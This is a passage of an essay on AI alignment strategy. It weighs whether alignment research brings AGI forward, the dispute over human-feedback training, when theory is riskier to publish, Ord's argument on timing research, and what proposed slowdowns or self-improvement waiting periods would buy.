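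Most people are unsure which of these is true. Someone who gives the prosaic view a 10 per cent chance should expect the project to bring AGI forward by about 71 days, and about half of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that nothing is missing. The commenter's point therefore makes by-products much less of a concern for a sceptic, who still can't ignore them entirely.

How much alignment research hastens AGI also depends on the strength of the prosaic claim. Another of Soares's readers argued that scaling is the only capabilities work that really affects timelines, so research on prompts or interpretability would hardly bring AGI closer. This follows from a strict version of the same-recipe claim, in which ingenuity adds almost nothing. The by-products of alignment research matter more under the same-family claim, because alignment researchers may invent one of the training stages that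 AGI needs.

### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano helped bring about such a stage. In 2023 he defended his 2017–2020 work on human feedback at OpenAI against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He had wanted to build more ambitious methods on it, such as iterated amplification, which also require a system to learn from expensive human judgements. He argued that researchers could not study where human feedback fails, or persuade others to care, until somebody had made it work.

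He thought little time would be lost, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, and others would eventually have developed the method anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was there. Three tenths of a per cent of three years is about three days, so this work perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also expected that holding the method back would make people underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly when they found out.

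A commenter thought the downside was far larger. They argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capabilities research as an investment of about $10 billion. They also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own system for training on human feedback, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined. That is a little surprising if the method was bound to appear soon.

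Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have made a chatbot nearly as good. He argued that ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had not realised what language models could do, and that people would probably have found out when GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on his view ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by a few months at most.

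The size of ChatGPT's effect remains a guess because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the disagreement is mostly about how soon someone else would have done the same thing, and Soares's argument depends on the answer in each case. Bringing AGI forward by a few days would be worth it for a method that much later alignment research builds on, but bringing it forward by a year might not be if alignment really needs 25 years of serial research.

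### When theory is riskier to publish

If insights are missing, publishing conceptual work may be more dangerous than publishing engineering work. Alignment theorists try to understand how minds, goals and planning work, and some of what they discover might also be what AGI developers lack. If a theorist finds and publishes one of the three missing insights in the model above, AGI arrives about three and a half years sooner on average, compared with 38 days sooner for the engineering project. A theoretical project with more than about a 3 per cent chance of doing this would therefore speed up AGI more, in expectation, than the engineering project.

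One reader raised a related worry about interpretability. A tool for understanding networks might reveal a crude general method of searching for solutions in a large one. If the tool were public, every laboratory could find the method and might see how to strengthen it.

Soares acknowledges that unusual research, though less likely to shorten timelines, could shorten them by more, whereas someone else will probably reach a mainstream result a few months or years later anyway. He still feels more positive about theory, partly because it makes progress on the serial part of alignment. He also thinks that theorists are more likely to keep a dangerous result to themselves, and that most machine learning researchers are focused on other things and might not act on a leak. Byrnes already declines to discuss some of his reasons for thinking that language models won't reach AGI, because he considers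 the information hazardous.

Secrecy can hold back serial research. If each step depends on the last and different people take the steps, a theorist who withholds a result may stop the next person from continuing. A small group can share its results privately, but then fewer people can catch mistakes.

On the prosaic view, there is less reason to keep theory secret. Developers don't need to know how intelligence works, so theorists who explain it don't help them much. The by-products of alignment research to worry about are better training methods and anything else that makes scaling cheaper.

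### What is best done early

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines when different kinds of work are most valuable. It covers all threats to humanity's future, with AI as one of its main examples. His argument for waiting is that we are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the approach was wrong, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

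Some work loses value if people postpone it. Changing direction sooner means less effort goes into the wrong problem, and earlier training and better organisation bring benefits for longer. Money and recruits gained early can also grow. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. He recommended giving more attention to these activities over the next decade, and more to specific research after that.

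Which alignment work is most useful now depends on how long we have before AGI. If a field grows by 15 per cent a year, an early recruit's contribution grows about 33-fold in 25 years but only doubles in 5. When AGI is near, researchers can also see roughly what they will have to align. Someone who expects prosaic AGI in five years therefore has good reason to do specific research now, while someone who expects a long wait for new ideas has more reason to train people and keep their options open.

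Ord also counted serial depth as a reason to start early, but it was the consideration he was least certain of. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how they compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

That doubt has large consequences. Ord used expert surveys to estimate that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If alignment needs a two-year chain, researchers could follow his advice and start the chain decades later. If it needs Soares's 25-year chain, they had to start between 2014 and 2024, the very decade that Ord recommended giving largely to other things. (He did allow for some early research, for example to find out which risks were real or to attract academics to the subject.)

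Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be certain when transformative AI will arrive and that this uncertainty should shape the whole community's portfolio of work. Unlike a single researcher, a community can have some members run experiments that will be useful within two years while others start on theory that will be useful only if AGI is late.

### What a delay buys

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people used the time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for interpretability, model testing and evaluation, and greater "operational excellence" at the laboratories.

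A slowdown of this length is most clearly useful if neither side needs long serial research. In the running example, two extra years move AGI from 5 years away to 7, so about 290 alignment researchers could finish in time instead of 400. Much of what Amodei proposes is work that many people can do at once on existing models. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's AI is safe. With ten such stages, two extra years would add about two and a half months to each.

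If alignment needs a long chain of serial research but AGI does not, the same two years leave alignment 18 years late instead of 20. The extra time would not help if the shortfall were known to be 20 years, but its length is uncertain. Suppose the shortfall is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years. Each extra year then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, so two years add 10. The shortfall would probably have to be small for the extra time to reduce risk as much as Amodei expects.

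Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees with him on this point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland doesn't think we are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks that making the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown", even if AI helps with safety research. The United States leads China by much less than that, so he concludes that a long enough delay probably requires an international agreement.

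The value of an extra year can also depend on when it comes. A theorist who doesn't need to study models gains as much from a year now as from one later, but a researcher who needs to observe dangerous behaviour gains more from a later year, when there are more capable models to study. A later year would also be worth more to the theorist if AI systems could by then do conceptual research five times as fast as people, since two calendar years would contain ten years' worth of research steps. But the same systems could speed up capabilities research, so the theorist would gain this advantage only if developers prevented that.

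Amodei (2026) proposes a rule with roughly that purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable but calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, possibly including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, although Lifland suspects this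 is slightly too low. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but even the longest delay is less than half of the one year that Amodei mentions.

If capabilities research needs a long chain of serial steps and alignment research doesn't, alignment researchers finish first anyway, so delaying AGI has little safety value. It would also postpone the benefits of AI, a concern Amodei takes seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A limit on training compute might not delay AGI. If the limit means there is enough effective compute in 7 years instead of 5, but the missing insights take 20, AGI still arrives in 20.

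The same limit would be useless if AGI and alignment both need long chains of serial research, even though alignment would then be 5 years late and need the extra time. Delaying AGI would require slowing the search for insights, which a waiting period might do if AI systems contribute to that search. Researchers who found a missing insight could also decide not to publish or use it. If such insights take 4 years on average to find, everyone else might need about that long to find it themselves.
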